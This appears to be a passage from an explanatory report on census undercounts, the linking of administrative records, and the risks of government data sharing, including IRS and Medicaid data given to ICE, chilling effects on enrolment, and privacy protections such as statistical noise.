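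The starting count can change a population estimate substantially. Vink (2026), in *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030*, reports that the Bureau's estimate of New York City's population in July 2020 rose from 8.25 million to 8.75 million once it used the 2020 census as its base. Only some of that rise would reflect changes in how well the census counted people. Vink, a demographer who chairs a committee of state experts on the estimates, warns that the proposed 2030 census rule would leave out residents whom the Bureau would then have to add back.

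### Whether the money reaches the people who were missed

GAO calculated only state totals, and no published study appears to have traced whether the extra money reached the people whose omission justified it. Each programme's rules give some idea of where it would go.

Through Medicaid, the federal government reimburses states for a share of what they spend on care for enrolled people. If a corrected count raises that share, a state recovers more of what it already spends. It could use the savings to find and enrol other eligible people, but it could also cut taxes or repair a bridge. Highway construction, the second-largest of the grants that GAO listed for 2004, is more like the open clinic, since an uncounted resident can drive on the new road.

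Someone the census missed may still be enrolled in a programme. If a toddler has Medicaid but her parents left her off the census form, a corrected count helps pay for a service she already uses. A man missing from both the census and the programme's register gets nothing from the correction unless the state spends some of the money it brings in on finding him.

An agency could measure this directly by saving a copy of its register before a corrected total takes effect, then checking how many of the people who receive the additional help were not in the copy. If B filled its 20 extra places from the register, that number would be zero.

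## Whether being recorded is safe

Some people stay out of administrative records as a precaution, but linking files, estimating the gap, recruiting through acquaintances and offering a separate route all treat absence as a fault to repair. A man with an outstanding warrant may skip a housing interview because he expects the police to ask the agency for his address. A father behind on child support may work for cash because American employers must report new hires to a directory that enforcement agencies search. A mother may turn down a nurse's visits because the nurse has a legal duty to report suspected neglect.

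People who favour fuller records point out that an agency can't give a room to someone it can't find. Critics reply that the officials who collect an address today can't control how a later government will use it. Both claims are true, and which matters more depends on who else can get the record and how many people would give up the service to avoid being recorded.

### Too much data on poor families

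In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks argues that Allegheny County holds too many records on poor families. When someone phones the county to report possible abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the family's records to produce a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will later place the child in foster care. A staff member then decides whether to investigate. The records come largely from public services, including publicly funded mental health care, benefits and jails. A family that pays privately for a therapist or a drug clinic does not generate these records. Eubanks concludes that the tool treats poverty as bad parenting.

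The county and the developers reply that the tool runs only after someone makes a report, and that staff could already search the same files by hand. They also stress that the score does not decide the case. The developers later compared scores with hospital records and found more injuries among high-scoring children.

That is good evidence that the scores reflect danger and not only a family's past dealings with the county. It doesn't fully answer Eubanks, because a privately insured child could be in as much danger as a publicly insured one and score lower. A closer test would check whether, among children with similar injuries, those on public insurance had higher scores.

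The same record can help a person at one agency and hurt her at another. In Allegheny County, a jail booking or psychiatric admission can raise someone's priority for housing, but it may also raise her risk score if a neighbour reports her to the child abuse line. A mother who moves between relatives' flats might have years of child welfare notes but no housing record, because she has never asked for a shelter bed.

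The experimental 2020 record count suggested that many undocumented immigrants appear only in tax files. A housing agency can't search those files, but in 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, made an agreement to obtain information from them.

### Tax and health records in immigration enforcement

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned 47,289 addresses, fewer than 4% of those requested.

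Tax law allows the IRS to give ICE taxpayer information for criminal investigations, but the request must include the taxpayer's address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. The IRS matched names and taxpayer numbers for 42,695 of the addresses. It required only that the address field contain a number that could be a postcode, and did not compare ICE's address with its own. Some entries read "Unknown Address". One ICE employee received the results for all of the roughly 47,000 people.

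Medicaid enrollees had a similar experience. News emerged in June 2025 that the government was giving ICE Medicaid data, including names, addresses and citizenship status, according to Public Health Watch (2026). NPR's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that ICE later rescinded a 2013 policy against using such data for immigration enforcement.

The table lists the main rulings. Its sources are the Congressional Research Service for the rulings on tax data, and the Bangor Daily News (2026) and Becker's (*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*) for those on Medicaid.

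| Date | Data | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Tax | A Washington judge barred the IRS from sharing data with ICE except in strict compliance with the law |
| December 2025 | Medicaid | A San Francisco judge let ICE obtain basic details, but not data on citizens or permanent residents, in the states that had sued |
| 5 February 2026 | Tax | A Massachusetts judge barred ICE from using the addresses it had received |
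| 24 February 2026 | Tax | The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement itself was probably lawful |
| 3 September 2026 | Medicaid | The San Francisco judge ruled that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas |
| 8 September 2026 | Tax | The appeals court upheld the November order because the IRS's procedure was probably unlawful |

The two appeals rulings are compatible because the first concerned the text of the agreement and the second how the IRS carried it out. ICE could therefore probably still get addresses lawfully through a more careful procedure. The government has appealed the Massachusetts order. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* describes an October hearing at which the judges worried that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

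The protection of a person's Medicaid data from ICE depends on where they live. The San Francisco court did not limit what ICE may obtain from the 28 states that did not sue. Even the states that sued complained in March that the federal government was sharing more than the court's order allowed (CHLPI, 2026).

CBS News counts seven state measures that go beyond federal requirements on reporting people suspected of being in the country illegally. KFF Health News interviewed a mother in Louisiana who feared that her children would lose Medicaid because of a new state law, although she was not applying for herself.

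### Who stopped enrolling

The best recent measurement comes from California, which had opened Medi-Cal, its version of Medicaid, to undocumented adults on low incomes. In *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, Ong, Luebeck and colleagues (2026) found that enrolment in this expansion group fell by 4.8% in the second half of 2025, compared with 2.3% among other adults. They divided the group's loss of about 70,000 people as follows.

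| Part of the decline | People |
|---|---|
| Expected if the group had followed the trend among other adults | 33,400 |
| Possibly due directly to ICE arrests | 13,700 |
| Unexplained | 22,900 |

Ong and colleagues consider the unexplained part consistent with a chilling effect, in which eligible people avoid a programme out of fear, but do not claim to have proved one. The governor's May 2025 proposal to close the programme to new undocumented adults may also have deterred people. Public Health Watch attributes much of the decline to that kind of state action and to the federal budget law.

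The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. In the first half of the year, the expansion group grew by 1.9% while enrolment among other adults shrank by 1.3%. If that gap in growth had continued, the expansion group's excess loss would have been about 83,000, not the 36,600 in the last two rows. But the programme was fairly new and might have stopped growing anyway. The comparison group also includes citizens with undocumented relatives, and if some of them left out of fear, part of the effect is hidden in the first row.

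None of this separates the effect of data sharing from that of the raids and arrests, which increased in the same month that the sharing became known. An earlier study, *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018), has a stronger design. It used the gradual spread of a programme that checked the immigration status of people whom local police arrested. Hispanic citizens, who could not be deported themselves, became less likely to sign up for food stamps and health insurance.

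Forecasts for the next few years are much larger. In July 2026 the government issued a new "public charge" rule on when officials may refuse residence to immigrants who seem likely to depend on public support. KFF's *New Public Charge Policies Will Likely Lead to Decreased Enrollment* (2026) predicts that between 1.4 and 4.1 million people could leave Medicaid and the related children's programme because of the rule and other immigration-related fears. The effect may last, since KFF Health News reports that some families kept avoiding benefits after the Biden administration rescinded an earlier version of the rule.

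### Who stopped answering surveys

Fear of being recorded can also damage the surveys that researchers use to find gaps in the records. The Current Population Survey interviews about 60,000 American households a month. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025), the number of respondents who were immigrants without citizenship fell by 16.6% between January and November 2025, while the numbers of both naturalised immigrants and people born in the country fell by about 6%. The survey's weighted estimate of the number of immigrants aged 16 and over fell by 1.86 million.

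Some had left the country and others had presumably stopped answering. The St. Louis Fed tried to separate the two groups using employers' job counts. If the native-born adult population grew by a million and 59% of those additional adults worked, they would have filled 590,000 jobs. Employers had added only about 512,000 on a comparable measure, so immigrants must have lost 78,000 jobs. At the immigrant employment rate of 63.5%, that implies about 123,000 fewer immigrants. A lower estimate of job growth raises that number to 627,000, still far below 1.86 million.

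This calculation is sensitive to small errors. There are about 222 million native-born adults, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in their employment rate would change the estimate by about 350,000 immigrants.

Camarota and Zeigler (2025), in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, argue that most or all of the decline is real. They work for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. They found no sudden fall in the overall response rate through August, and no increase in people declining to say where they were born. When the response rate jumped in August, the number of immigrants stayed the same.

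However, immigrants without citizenship made up only 7% of respondents in January, so their extra ten-point fall would lower the overall rate by less than one point. People who refuse the whole interview are also never asked where they were born. The 2025 government shutdown makes the later figures harder to interpret. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) notes that the shutdown cancelled the October survey and examines whether it also affected response rates.

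The Center for Immigration Studies' *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* later put the decline at 1.1 million by February 2026, using new survey weights. Departures and refusals probably both contributed, but the survey can't show how much each did.

### When governments used population data against the people counted

In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson document much older cases. The Nazi occupiers of the Netherlands, for example, used its population register, which listed people's religion, to help find Jews. About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. A complete list with current addresses made the deportations easier, but the register was not the only difference between these countries. The form of German rule also differed, and in 1941 the occupiers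 ordered Dutch Jews to register separately.

Seltzer and Anderson also studied the American census. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army small-area counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it plan their removal from the West Coast even though the counts included no names. Congress then suspended census confidentiality for war purposes, and in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

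These cases are extreme, and most registers never lead to anything like them. But they show that the reason officials collect data doesn't reliably predict how it will later be used.

### Safeguards and their limits

Title 13 of the US Code requires the Census Bureau to keep personal information confidential, including its copies of tax and Medicaid records, but the IRS and the health department keep their own copies under different laws. Congress can also change census confidentiality law, as it did in 1942.

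Published tables need protection too. If one table shows 41 foreign-born residents in a district and another shows 38 in the same district without one apartment building, anyone can subtract to find that three live in the building. The Bureau can prevent this by adding small random errors, known as noise, to the figures. It can also round them, but rounding to the nearest ten would show a community of four people as zero.

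In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the use of noise in its statistical data products, with the stated aim of accuracy. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, gives preference to rounding and similar methods and allows the Census Bureau to withhold figures as a last resort. *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), by the data users' association APDU, predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. The Census Project (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary in September because the order had already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. Small groups have the most to lose, since they need both local figures and protection from identification.

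An anonymous survey can estimate how many people a register misses without adding anyone to it. But it can still put people at risk. King County's interviewers recorded partial names and birth dates, which could identify someone in a small group when combined with other details. Police could also use a map of where people sleep to clear them out as easily as outreach workers could use it to reach them.

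**Community control.** Under the OCAP principles, developed by First Nations in Canada, communities own their data, control its use, have access to it and physically possess it. Possession matters most for safety, because an official who wants the data must ask the community for it. A court may still order its release, and community leaders may not represent every member's interests, such as those of a woman hiding from a violent relative. Undocumented immigrants in a large city may have no shared organization to hold their data.

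**Services without identity records.** A soup kitchen can feed people without asking who they are. A clinic can give a patient a numbered card and file her notes under the number, but if she loses the card, the clinic may not be able to find her notes. Working without identity records is harder when the help is expensive. A housing agency has to stop one person from claiming two flats and be able to reach the next person on the list when a flat becomes free.

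### Testing a linkage plan locally

A county that wants to link its clinic and housing records could first ask the people affected whether they accept the terms. They would need to know which agencies could see the record, how long the county would keep it, and how staff would respond if ICE or the police asked for it. The Beeck Center's *Built on Trust* describes interviews of this kind with 12 young mothers in California, held while federal requests for benefits data were increasing. Twelve interviews can reveal worries that officials had missed, but not how common they are. To find that out, the county would need a larger survey that includes people who avoid the clinic, preferably run by an organisation that people trust.

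The county could then link records in some districts a year before the others. Suppose monthly clinic visits fall from 5,000 to 4,700 in the linked districts and rise from 5,000 to 5,100 in the others. If the two sets of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend, linkage has reduced visits in the linked districts by about 400 a month.

Enrolment needs more care, because linkage can add people automatically while driving others away. If it enrols 300 people and 200 leave out of fear, the total rises by 100 and the plan looks like a success. The county should count new enrolments and departures separately, and try to find out why people left.

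Being recorded is safe only as long as the rules protecting the records remain in force. Medicaid enrollees who gave their addresses under the 2013 policy could not have known that ICE would withdraw it twelve years later. A county can reduce that risk by deleting addresses it no longer needs, since a later government can't obtain deleted records even if it rescinds the policy.
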